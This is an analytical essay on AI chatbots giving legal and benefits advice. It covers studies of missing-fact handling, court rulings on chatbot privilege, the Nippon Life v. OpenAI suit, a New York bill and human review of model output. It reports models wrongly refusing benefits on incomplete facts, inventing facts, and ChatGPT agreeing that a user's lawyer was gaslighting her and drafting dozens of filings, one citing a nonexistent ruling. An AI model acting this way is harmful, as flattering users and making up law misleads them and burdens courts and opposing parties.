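| Whether similar workers accepted the cut | Nothing | Did they stay on at the lower rate? |
| The employer's finances and the wider economy | The employer's own explanation | Is there evidence that the employer was short of money? |
| Whether the lost pay was for overtime or particular shifts | Only the hourly rates | Did the $35 include a shift premium, and had the employer guaranteed it? |
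| Whether the worker objected | The worker quit within a week | Did the worker object before leaving, or agree to the new rate at first? |

The answers could change the result. The cut looks more reasonable if the whole workforce took it during a slump and stayed than if the employer singled out one person. The last row is debatable because quitting so soon is some evidence of an objection, and competent adjudicators might disagree about whether they needed to ask.

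Such considerations often appear only in an agency's internal guide, so even a claimant who read the statute carefully might not know to mention them.

### What the four systems did

Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions on Colorado unemployment law, some about the rules in general and others about particular claims. They withheld one to four critical facts from 56% of the questions, so that the only correct answer was that the case was inconclusive.

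The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from uploaded documents. Every system received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance. The table shows the share of correct answers with an ordinary prompt and, for three of the systems, with stronger instructions about missing facts.

| System | Complete cases, ordinary prompt | Incomplete cases, ordinary prompt | Complete cases, stronger instructions | Incomplete cases, stronger instructions |
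|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the ordinary prompt, the systems averaged 15% on incomplete cases. Their overall scores ranged from 42% to 54%, while answering "inconclusive" to every question would have scored 56%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. It seems to have treated missing facts as evidence against the claimant. For someone out of work, a wrong refusal means lost income. A wrong approval does less harm at first, but the agency may later demand the money back.

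Cases with only one missing fact were especially hard. Sonnet and NotebookLM each got 7% of them right, while GPT-5.2 got 70% right on cases with four missing facts. Human reviewers probably struggle with one missing fact too, because a single gap is easy to miss in an otherwise complete file.

The ordinary prompt behind the 15% figure told the systems to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" and never mentioned the option of deferring, so some of their apparent presumptuousness came from following the prompt. The figure is still a fair picture of what a busy official would get by asking for a decision without thinking about missing facts.

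Models did somewhat better in LexPilot, where Zhang and colleagues sent the students' incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The models predicted a verdict outright in 34% to 41% of cases and plainly stated that the information was inadequate in only 4% to 7%. But another 27% to 35% of the answers explained how the outcome might depend on the missing details. A conditional answer such as "You have a good case if you objected to the cut" is useful to a claimant, and arguably better than a bare refusal to answer.

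Giving the systems the right legal materials didn't solve the problem and may have contributed to it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous or incomplete question but rarely ask for clarification. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. Those were general questions, though, and Afane and colleagues didn't test their systems without the legal materials.

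### The trade-off between deciding and deferring

To address missing facts, the stronger instructions told the model to answer "Inconclusive" when it lacked critical information, to list what it needed and to assume nothing unstated. They also told it to take some routine matters for granted, such as that the claimant was available for work.

With these instructions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones. An agency that switched to them would issue far fewer unfounded decisions but also delay many claims that were ready to decide. Afane and colleagues call this the determination–deferral trade-off.

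The evidence for a general trade-off between performance on complete and incomplete cases is weaker than the name suggests. Gemini 3 lost only two points on complete cases (about two questions) and gained 50 on incomplete ones. Sonnet improved on both. However, both models were much worse than GPT-5.2 at noticing missing facts, and if they had matched it, they might have lost about as much accuracy on complete cases as it did.

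Afane and colleagues then added five established reasoning techniques to GPT-5.2's stronger instructions, including having the model work step by step and having several copies of it debate. These changes mostly improved accuracy on either complete or incomplete cases at the expense of the other. The techniques alone raised accuracy on complete cases to between 76% and 87% but cut it on incomplete ones to between 49% and 64%. When the prompts also told the model to identify gaps, accuracy fell to between 50% and 74% on complete cases and rose to between 84% and 96% on incomplete ones.

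The best balance depends on what a needless question costs compared with a wrong refusal. It also depends on how many claims are incomplete, and in practice most may be. In a separate Colorado trial, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, found that adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims, although the trial involved just eight adjudicators and only claims that began with someone quitting. If 87% of claims were incomplete, GPT-5.2 with the stronger instructions would have an overall accuracy of

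13% × 68% + 87% × 90% ≈ 87%

The rubber stamp would also score 87% without ever deciding a claim, so an agency choosing a system should ask for the two accuracy figures separately.

### A checklist before the decision

Legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s followed hand-written decision trees and stopped when a required fact was missing. They fell out of favour because experts had to encode every provision by hand and the systems broke easily when the law changed. Afane and colleagues use SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists) to try to make a language model stop when it lacks a required fact, as the older systems did.

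Hand-written rules don't guarantee that a program will flag missing facts. As Xiao and Cai note, SARA's rules treat an exception as absent unless the facts prove it. If the description of Alice's case left out her son, the Prolog program would tax her as a single person without flagging the omission.

SPEC makes the model look for an information gap before it decides. Let R be the set of requirements that the law imposes for this kind of case, and F the facts stated in the question. The gap G is the set of requirements that those facts don't satisfy:

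G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by F}

If G is empty, the system decides the case. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive" and lists what is missing. In the pay-cut case, "the cut was unreasonable" belongs in G until somebody finds out how the employer treated the other workers.

The formula is too strict if read literally, because a requirement can be unsatisfied either because nobody knows the answer or because the facts show that the claimant fails it. If the worker had signed an agreement to work for $25, an adjudicator could refuse the claim without asking about the employer's finances. SPEC got 90% of the ineligible cases right, so it evidently handles such cases, but a programmer who followed only the formula could build a system that kept asking questions about hopeless claims.

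Software first retrieves the relevant passages from the legal materials, keeping each requirement whole. The model then works through three steps in separate calls:

1. It turns the passages into a checklist of statutory requirements, other considerations and principles from past rulings. It makes no judgement about the claim yet.
2. It compares the checklist with the facts. It marks an item as satisfied only if it can quote the supporting words, and otherwise decides whether the gap is critical. If the worker and the employer disagree about something that would settle the case, that counts as a critical gap.
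3. It reviews the checklist and the comparison. It can overturn earlier marks, including by accepting a fact that follows reasonably from the others, and it decides whether the case is ready.

Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC got 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete ones right. It still made unfounded decisions in about 15 of the 139 incomplete cases. Afane and colleagues also removed or merged parts of the method to see which mattered.

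| Version | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |
| Same instructions for every question, instead of tailored ones | 86% | 83% |
| All three steps in one call | 83% | 75% |
| Checklist and comparison merged | 85% | 73% |
| Comparison and review merged | 85% | 70% |

The table doesn't quite support Afane and colleagues' conclusion that the separate review contributes most. The version with everything in one call also has no separate review, yet it did slightly better than the two partly merged versions. These gaps amount to a handful of questions. The results do support keeping all three steps separate.

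The checklist seems to matter more than the number of calls. On incomplete cases, Sonnet scored 8% with the ordinary prompt, 44% with stronger instructions, 75% when it went through the checklist in a single call, and 89% with full SPEC. An agency that couldn't afford the extra computing could get much of the benefit from the single-call version.

SPEC doesn't remove the trade-off for every model. With GPT-5.2, it deferred readily but was more hesitant on complete cases, and with Gemini 3 it leaned towards deciding. Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in real adjudication, where more claims are incomplete. That holds against the ordinary prompts, but if 87% of claims were incomplete, SPEC's lead over GPT-5.2 with stronger instructions would shrink from nine points to two.

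### How far the results carry

In the Stanford study, Afane and colleagues wrote complete scenarios and then took facts out, which left unusually tidy gaps. In real files, the fact is often there but vague, or the two sides contradict each other, or people disagree about whether it matters. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest testing SPEC on actual claims.

A false statement may be a bigger problem than a missing fact. SPEC accepts any stated fact that nothing else in the question contradicts. That is reasonable in casework, where the employer can reply. In self-help, the model gets only the claimant's account. A claimant who wrongly believes that the employer guaranteed the shift premium would therefore get a tick on the checklist.

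The study also covers only one area of law in one state, and SPEC depends on a guide that lists what an adjudicator needs to know. Many areas of law have no such guide. Colorado's isn't public, so other researchers can use the 250 questions but can't fully reproduce the results. The same team wrote the questions and designed the method, and the paper doesn't describe any questions kept back for a final test, so 89% may be too high. The team also didn't have adjudicators use SPEC, so it's only a guess that a list of missing facts would help a reviewer more than a confident refusal would.

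### Whether newer models ask

Research on other areas of law suggests that the problem isn't limited to Colorado. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) contains 58 complete legal queries and 144 versions with material facts removed, covering six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. Practising attorneys annotated the queries. The ten models tested identified a median of 44% of the missing elements. Models either hedged about everything or made up the facts they needed without saying so. None both qualified its answers to the incomplete queries and answered the complete ones directly.

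LexPilot tests more recent models. Zhang and colleagues used Chinese court judgments to build 432 pairs of consultations, each with one complete version and one lacking a decisive detail. They told each model to predict the verdict if it could and ask a question if it couldn't. Claude Opus 5 correctly recognised 84% of the incomplete consultations but only 61% of the complete ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly the same results. So these models usually do ask for missing facts when told to, but they also often ask when nothing decisive is missing. LexPilot doesn't cover Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, which may be better.

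Asking also helps only if the question is good. When Zhang and colleagues required Claude Opus 5 to ask a question, it failed to ask a relevant, answerable one within two rounds in 26% of consultations. They then measured how well its predictions agreed with the court's verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| What Claude Opus 5 had to work with | Agreement with the court |
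|---|---|
| Incomplete consultation, irrelevant questions | 0.39 |
| Incomplete consultation, no questions | 0.43 |
| Incomplete consultation, up to three rounds of its own questions | 0.52 |
| Incomplete consultation, questions that recovered the missing facts | 0.56 |
| Complete consultation | 0.65 |

The model did worse with irrelevant questions than with no questions. Its own questions closed less than half of the gap between the incomplete and the complete consultation, even though the simulated client answered promptly and truthfully. When the client first gave a wrong or partial answer and then corrected it, agreement fell to 0.45, erasing most of the gain from asking.

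*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on whole interviews. Each model questioned simulated clients in 461 cases from Chinese and US law and then wrote a legal memo. The best model, GPT-5.5, gathered 84% of the relevant facts but covered only 58% of the inquiries that legal experts thought necessary. Clients' beliefs differed from the court record on more than two-thirds of the facts, so a good interviewer had to check what clients said as well as ask about what they left out. The models did worse with clients who deferred to them or said little, although these clients most need someone to ask the right questions.

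## What a professional adviser provides besides an answer

Suppose Alice asks a chatbot how much tax she owes, and it correctly replies that she is a surviving spouse and owes $9,203. An accountant would have charged her for the same figure, but the fee would also have covered several other things, most of which matter only when an answer is wrong.

Before answering, a good accountant asks where Alice's son lives and who supports him, even if she doesn't think to mention it. Newer models often ask such questions too when instructed to, so software may well take over this part of the job. The other parts depend on the adviser's legal position, so greater accuracy would not help a model provide them.

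An adviser who takes on a client owes a duty of care, which means working as competently as a reasonable member of the profession would. If the adviser fails to do this and the client loses money as a result, the client can sue for malpractice. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), the legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis says that a malpractice claim needs some kind of contract in which the adviser agrees to give advice. OpenAI's terms disclaim any such agreement, so Alice would have trouble suing for malpractice over a chatbot's mistake, even one that no accountant would make.

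Lawyers also owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, and they owe the court a duty not to file baseless claims. So a client is partly paying for someone who will sometimes refuse to do what the client wants.

Professional advisers are also licensed. The state screens them and can stop them from practising. Koenecke and colleagues describe licensing as a response to the client's inability to judge the work. They think it debatable how well licensing works, but they doubt that AI can easily substitute for it. Reckless advice may end a lawyer's career, but a company may never learn that its chatbot gave such advice.

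The protection that professional advisers provide is patchy. In most US states, anyone can prepare tax returns for a fee after registering with the federal tax agency. Most states also let lawyers practise without malpractice insurance, so a client who wins a claim may collect nothing. Solicitors' firms in England and Wales must carry insurance.

### When advice excuses a tax penalty

Relying on an adviser can also change how the law treats the client. Suppose the error in Alice's case were reversed, and her son had moved in with his grandmother at the end of 2016. Alice then isn't a surviving spouse for 2017 and owes $11,127 (for simplicity, her taxable income is still $50,000), but she files as one and pays only $9,203.

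When the tax agency finds out, Alice owes the missing $1,924 plus interest. If she was negligent, she also owes a penalty of 20% of the underpayment:

20% × ($11,127 − $9,203) = $384.80

She can avoid the penalty by showing that she had reasonable cause for the mistake and acted in good faith. Relying on a professional is a common way to show this, and the US Tax Court set out a three-part test for such reliance in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000). The table shows how the test applies to an accountant and a chatbot.

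| What Alice must show | If she used an accountant | If she used a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify relying on them | A licence and experience with personal returns would normally be enough | A high score on tax tests might show expertise, but the chatbot has no professional standing |
| She gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information | Her emails and the accountant's notes may show it | The chat log shows exactly what she typed |
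| She actually relied, in good faith, on the adviser's judgement | She filed the return that the accountant prepared | She filed what the chatbot told her to, after agreeing to terms that warned against relying on it |

If Alice told the accountant where her son lived and the accountant misread the definition of "surviving spouse", she should not owe the $384.80 penalty. She would still owe the $1,924, because advice excuses only the penalty. If she never mentioned that her son had moved out, she would probably fail the second part of the test. An accountant who asks the right questions therefore makes an error less likely and helps her show that she disclosed the facts.

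The chatbot probably fails the first part of the test. Treasury regulations also define advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer", and a language model isn't a person. Alice could argue that the company behind it is one, since tax law treats corporations as persons. But the company would reply that it never analysed her case and that she agreed not to treat the output as professional advice.

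The closest rulings concern ordinary tax software. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court refused to excuse a taxpayer who blamed his program, because such software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it". That reasoning doesn't apply well to a chatbot, because a user could enter every relevant fact and still get the wrong rule. That user would have a better excuse than Bunney had, but still would not have relied on a professional.

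Alice might do better with the general defence. Courts consider all the circumstances, above all how hard the taxpayer tried to get the tax right. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the Tax Court excused a man who had made an isolated data-entry mistake in his tax program. Alice's chat log would be decent evidence of effort if she had used the chatbot to find the official guidance, read it and made an honest mistake, but it would be evidence against her if she had just copied the chatbot's figure.

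Relying on a source other than a licensed individual can also excuse a taxpayer from a penalty. In 2021 the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, announced that it would consider a taxpayer's reasonable, good-faith reliance on its published answers to common questions when deciding on penalties, even if it later changed the answer. Those answers come from the agency that administers the tax, and a commercial chatbot, however accurate, has no comparable body behind it.

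### Whether a chat is confidential

Attorney–client privilege lets clients refuse to disclose confidential conversations held to get legal advice, so they can speak freely to a lawyer. A separate doctrine, work-product protection, protects material prepared for a lawsuit from disclosure to the other side. On February 10, 2026, two federal judges reached different results on whether these doctrines cover material that people create with chatbots.

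The New York case involved Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers hadn't suggested it. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them.

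Judge Rakoff held that Heppner's chats with Claude weren't privileged, for three reasons. First, Claude isn't a lawyer. Second, the chats weren't confidential, because users accept a privacy policy that lets Anthropic train on their conversations and disclose them to the authorities. Third, Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any, though Rakoff called this a closer call. Sending the chats to his lawyers later couldn't make them privileged. If the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, and an identical conversation could have been protected.

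Rakoff, drawing on the law professor Ira Robbins, also wrote that privilege depends on trust between people, such as a client's trust in a lawyer who must put the client's interests first and can be disciplined for failing to. On this view, making a chatbot more capable would not bring conversations with it any closer to being privileged.

Heppner's claim to work-product protection also failed. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had neither asked for the documents nor put their strategy into them. He acknowledged that another judge in the same court had read the doctrine more broadly.

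In the other case, Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment lawsuit in Michigan against Gilbarco and related companies. A defendant demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case, according to Hinshaw's *Attorneys Weigh In on Work Product, Attorney-Client Privilege in the AI Age*. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand. He reasoned that people lose work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Point Counterpoint Does AI Use Waive Work Product Privilege* (2026). Patti wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons". Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes a passage in which he reasoned that otherwise almost any modern way of drafting a document would forfeit protection.

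The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti didn't address attorney–client privilege. So neither judge treated talking to a chatbot like talking to a lawyer. But the rulings differ on whose preparation the work-product doctrine protects. Warner had no lawyer and was preparing her own case, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. Neither ruling binds other courts. Hinshaw lists a third 2026 case on the subject, *Morgan v. V2X* in Colorado.

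Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed into Claude had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it. So a client who pastes a lawyer's letter into a consumer chatbot to check it may give the other side a right to see the letter. Many people use chatbots to check their lawyers' work, and they probably don't know about this risk.

### Where information becomes advice

Anyone may explain what the law is, but in most places only licensed people may advise others what to do about it. "A tenant who ignores an eviction lawsuit can lose by default" is information, while "Your notice was defective, so file this answer by Friday" is advice, because it applies the law to one person's facts and recommends a step. Giving such advice without a licence can be the unauthorised practice of law, which US states define differently and sometimes punish as a crime.

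Books and forms fit this distinction fairly well. Bloomberg Government recounts how a court convicted a non-lawyer over a best-selling guide to estate planning, and how an appeal on free-speech grounds overturned the conviction in the 1960s. In 2014 South Carolina's supreme court allowed the website LegalZoom to help customers complete legal forms, because it was filling in what they had entered. Chatbots fit the distinction badly because the same program can explain eviction law in general and, one message later, read the tenant's notice and draft the answer.

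Immigration law, for example, narrowly limits who may represent people. Federal regulations allow lawyers and accredited representatives, who are non-lawyers approved by the Justice Department to work for recognised non-profits. They also allow supervised law students and graduates, and sometimes an official of the person's own government. An unpaid relative or friend may help in a particular case with permission. Immigration consultants don't qualify, although many immigrants pay them for help.

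The regulations also cover work outside the hearing room. They count studying the facts of a case and the applicable law and then giving advice as legal practice, except when someone only helps fill in blanks on official forms for a nominal fee. A chatbot that reads a refusal letter and recommends an appeal does much the same work. But the regulations were written for human representatives, and immigrants may represent themselves with whatever tools they like. The government doesn't pay for a lawyer, so many immigrants have no other source of advice.

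### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The most prominent lawsuit over a chatbot's legal help began when a client disliked her lawyer's answer. Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover through her employer's policy with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. Nippon paid her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow from 2019, then stopped in November 2021. She sued, then settled in January 2024 and gave up all further claims. The court dismissed her case with prejudice, so she couldn't bring it again.

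A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied that the case couldn't be reopened. According to the complaint by Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT agreed that he was. She fired her lawyers and had ChatGPT draft a motion to reopen the case. Another 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements followed.

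In February 2025 the judge refused, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She had just started another lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Over the next year she filed 44 motions and similar papers in that case, along with 14 requests for the court to accept disputed claims as established facts. One filing cited a ruling that doesn't exist. Nippon says she prepared all of these filings with ChatGPT's help.

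In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. It claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company argued ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal knowledge or skill to use. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own case should decide whether her arguments were proper. It called ChatGPT a research aid that improves access to the courts, and pointed out that users agree not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice.

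Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks that OpenAI wants to take two conflicting positions, that its product is good enough to help people in court and that it is too mindless to give advice. The two positions are compatible, since a book can teach someone to draft a motion without knowing anything. They are harder to reconcile for a program that reads a lawyer's letter and assesses it.

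In its reply, Nippon shifted its focus from ChatGPT to OpenAI. Nippon argues that if ChatGPT is a tool, its maker is responsible for it, and that OpenAI showed its intent through how it trained the model. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon cites Stanford research that found AI agents show signs legally associated with intent, such as persisting and adapting. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't enough and that the question is whether the AI desired the outcome. Nippon has since pointed the court to OpenAI's own account of a separate hacking incident, in which OpenAI described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

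The claim about the settlement looks weak on Nippon's own timeline. Dela Torre told her lawyer on January 3, 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and she began asking ChatGPT for legal help around January 7. The idea didn't come from ChatGPT, though ChatGPT may have encouraged her and made the filings possible.

The licensing claim doesn't depend on who had the idea. Illinois courts have long held that practicing law includes preparing court papers and advising clients on the law, and Nippon says ChatGPT did both. But Kalish points out that Nippon sued under a nineteenth-century statute written for unlicensed individuals instead of a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a person would have been less useful against the 1917 law, because OpenAI is a corporation.

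Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the case as a product-defect case, in which the design caused the harm and the invented ruling was beside the point. That seems right about the harm, because Nippon would still have had to answer dozens of filings about a dispute it had paid to end even if every citation had been genuine. Dela Torre already had a lawyer's opinion and used a chatbot to overrule it, so a lack of professional advice was not the problem either.

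The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish wrote about it, and no ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss it has been reported since.

### New York's chatbot bill

New York legislators have proposed a bill, S7263, to address chatbots that act as professionals. The bill has changed so much that descriptions of it from early 2026 are now misleading.

The original version of the New York bill would have made a chatbot's owner liable for any substantive response that would be unauthorised practice if a person gave it. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that users could have sued for their losses, and that a notice saying the chatbot wasn't human would not have been a defence.

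The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) that this went far beyond the sponsors' stated aim of stopping impersonation. A chatbot's owner could still have been liable even if the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI and told users to see a lawyer. The bill might also have covered a lawyer using AI to analyse rulings. A New York State Bar Association committee supported the bill but also wanted it narrower. In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the committee complained that the bill grouped law and medicine with fields such as interior design, and recommended starting with the professions where mistakes most threaten health, safety or constitutional rights.

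The Senate amended the bill in May. The current text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) bars an operator from knowingly letting its chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. A disclaimer still doesn't protect the operator, but the bill makes an exception when a user deliberately gets around the safeguards. Only the attorney general can enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The bill no longer lets users sue for damages, although its title still includes the phrase "imposing liability for damages".

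The change would matter in a case like Dela Torre's. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT did a lawyer's work, not that it claimed to be a lawyer. The original bill targeted that conduct, but the amended one probably wouldn't cover it. The amended bill also exempts developers that license their technology to others. If a housing website built a chatbot on OpenAI's model and the chatbot claimed to be a lawyer, the state could penalise the website but not OpenAI.

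The bill isn't law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists its most recent step as a referral to the Senate's rules committee on June 5, 2026. If it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends this month, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### People who have no adviser

These protections help only people who can get an adviser. Americans generally have no constitutional right to a lawyer in civil cases, which include most disputes over housing, debt and benefits. Koenecke and colleagues cite a finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, with over 90% of their substantial civil legal problems. For most of these people, the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, a relative or giving up. Many of them would get no answer if the law required a professional to check each one.

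Many people already use AI instead of waiting for a professional adviser. Kalish cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT came out. The software makes mistakes, so the exact figure is doubtful, but judges report the same trend.

Some of these people win. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a California tenant who had lost an eviction case at trial, used ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity to prepare her appeal, won, and avoided roughly $55,000 in penalties. In *Sohyon Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan let Warner withhold her AI materials from a company with professional lawyers, but the same order denied her request for sanctions against the company. Such cases show that people can win this way,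 but not how often they do, because the news rarely covers tenants who lose appeals with a chatbot's help.

There is also reason to suspect the profession's motives. Kalish recounts that many American states once let almost anyone practise law. Indiana's constitution of 1851 extended the right to every voter. Early restrictions were meant to protect clients from what an Illinois court in 1841 called the "unskillfulness of pretenders". By the time Illinois barred corporations from providing legal services in 1917, companies had become serious competitors to lawyers. Lawyers still have a large say in who may compete with them and an interest in defining legal advice broadly.

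But a rule that protects lawyers' incomes can also protect clients. Someone who can't afford a lawyer is often better off with a chatbot than with nothing, and banning the chatbot wouldn't get them a lawyer. With a chatbot, though, they have no one to sue for malpractice and, outside the uncertain protection that Warner won, no assurance that their chats will stay private. A regulator can let chatbots help and also make someone accountable for that help.

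### A law firm that runs on AI

In 2025, England's solicitors' regulator approved Garfield.Law, a firm built around an AI system. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. Its software drafts the reminder letters, the formal demand and the court papers. The simplest letter cost about £2 at launch. Few solicitors could afford to chase such small sums by hand. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reported a court victory for the firm in June 2026.

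The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised a firm rather than licensing the software. Named solicitors at the firm are accountable for everything the software produces and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must carry the same insurance as other solicitors' firms, keep clients' information confidential and check for conflicts of interest. The software can't take a step without the client's approval, and it can't suggest case law, which the regulator considered a high-risk area for invented material.

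A letter that Garfield sends to a debtor can therefore count as professional work even though a model wrote it. Debt recovery suits this arrangement unusually well because the claims are small, the steps are predictable, and most of the facts are on an invoice. An eviction or an asylum claim would be much harder to handle this way.

The arrangement also doesn't guarantee that a person reads each document. At launch, the founders planned to check every document at first and only samples later. A solicitor could then be responsible for a letter that no human had reviewed, though the client would still have someone to complain to.

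## What happens when people review model answers

A solicitor who reads one of Garfield's letters before it goes out protects the client only by noticing its mistakes. The solicitor could miss a mistake or change something that was right. DeonticBench assumes that human oversight reduces harm. Other researchers have run trials with caseworkers, adjudicators, law students and judges to test whether people get better results with a model's help, and the findings are mixed.

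### When review reduces errors

Whether review helps depends on three quantities. Let e be the share of model answers that are wrong, d the share of those wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

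Review therefore helps only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f.

To take some invented values, suppose a reviewer at a benefits agency corrects half of the model's errors (d = 0.5) and spoils one right answer in twenty (f = 0.05). If the model is wrong 15% of the time, review cuts the error rate:

15% × 0.5 + 85% × 0.05 = 11.75%

If the model is wrong only 4% of the time, the same reviewer makes things worse:

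4% × 0.5 + 96% × 0.05 = 6.8%

The break-even point is e = f/(d + f), which is about 9% here. An agency that switches to a better model can fall below that point even if its reviewers stay the same. It wouldn't find out by counting the errors reviewers catch, because that leaves out the errors they introduce. In practice, d and f would probably change too. A better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, and reviewers who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

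The formula counts all errors equally, though some do more harm than others. With the 4% model, the reviewer removes 2 errors per 100 answers and adds 4.8. Review could still be worthwhile if the model's errors did at least 2.4 times as much harm as the reviewer's, for example because the model wrongly refused benefits and the reviewer wrongly approved them. The formula also leaves out deferral.

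A useful special case is a reviewer who can't tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones and replaces some of them at random. If the reviewer replaces a share r of the answers and is wrong a share h of the time, the new error rate is

(1 − r)e + rh

This is lower than e only if h is lower than e, so overriding answers at random helps only when the reviewer is more accurate than the model. A less accurate reviewer can help only by being good at spotting which answers are wrong.

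### Caseworkers and a food-assistance chatbot

The best evidence on d and f comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food assistance but don't decide the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. The test was hard because the researchers based the questions on mistakes that auditors had found in real cases.

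The researchers randomly chose 31 caseworkers to work unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance and controlled how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% right | 57.1% |
| 80–93% right | 73.2% |
| 96–100% right | 76.3% |

Even poor suggestions from the chatbot helped caseworkers on average. Caseworkers' accuracy rose in step with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, and then lagged behind. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau". The caseworkers with the best suggestions would have scored at least 96% by accepting all of them, but they scored lower. On the hardest questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions got just 65% right.

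Wrong suggestions also made caseworkers much less accurate, especially on easy questions. Unaided caseworkers got these right 75% of the time, while those who saw a wrong suggestion got them right 29.7% of the time. Many evidently gave wrong answers to questions they would have got right without the suggestion.

The easy-question figures come from 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a right suggestion and others saw with a wrong one, so we can put real values into the formula. The last column below is f/(d + f), the error rate a model must exceed before review by these caseworkers would improve on the model's answers.

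| Questions | Caseworkers' own error rate | Wrong suggestions corrected (d) | Right suggestions spoiled (f) | Break-even model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 25% | 29.7% | 14.6% | 33% |
| Medium (11) | 46% | 22.2% | 20.9% | 48% |
| Hard (20) | 78% | 13.2% | 32.3% | 71% |
| All 35 | 62% | 18.5% | 27.1% | 59% |

On these questions, a caseworker's review would have made the answers worse unless the chatbot was wrong more than 59% of the time. The real chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, was right on 85% of all the multiple-choice questions used. At the rates in the bottom row, review would raise a 15% error rate to about 35%, though this is only an illustration because the 35 questions were harder than the rest.

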